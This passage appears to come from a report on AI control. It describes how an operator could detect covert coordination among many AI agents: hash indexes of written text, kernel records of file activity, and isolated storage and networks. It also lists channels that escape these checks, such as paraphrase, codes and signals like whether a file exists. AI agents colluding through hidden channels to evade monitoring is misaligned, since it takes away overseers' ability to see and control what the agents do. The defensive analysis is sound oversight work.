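To find the connection, the operator has to compare what different agents write and read. The monitor can avoid checking each of the 719,400 possible pairs among 1,200 agents by storing a hash of every passage that any agent writes in a shared index and looking up each passage that another agent reads. The index takes storage and puts text from unrelated tasks into one system. It also produces false matches when agents copy from the same manual, so the operator has to exclude known common sources. This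 method would miss paraphrases, codes, and signals that need no words, such as whether a certain file exists.

Kernel records can help with some of these cases because they don't depend on wording. If sensors cover both agents' programs, the records can show that one wrote a file and the other opened it, but not what the file contained. Many such pairs of events will be innocent. If the message board is on an outside server, the records show only that many agents contacted the same address.

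The operator can also remove the shared places by giving each agent its own storage and blocking every network connection that its task doesn't need. Agents that have to work on the same code can't be separated completely, and the operator may overlook a channel. So the shared index is still worth running, because an unexplained match between two agents with no common source suggests that the separation has failed.
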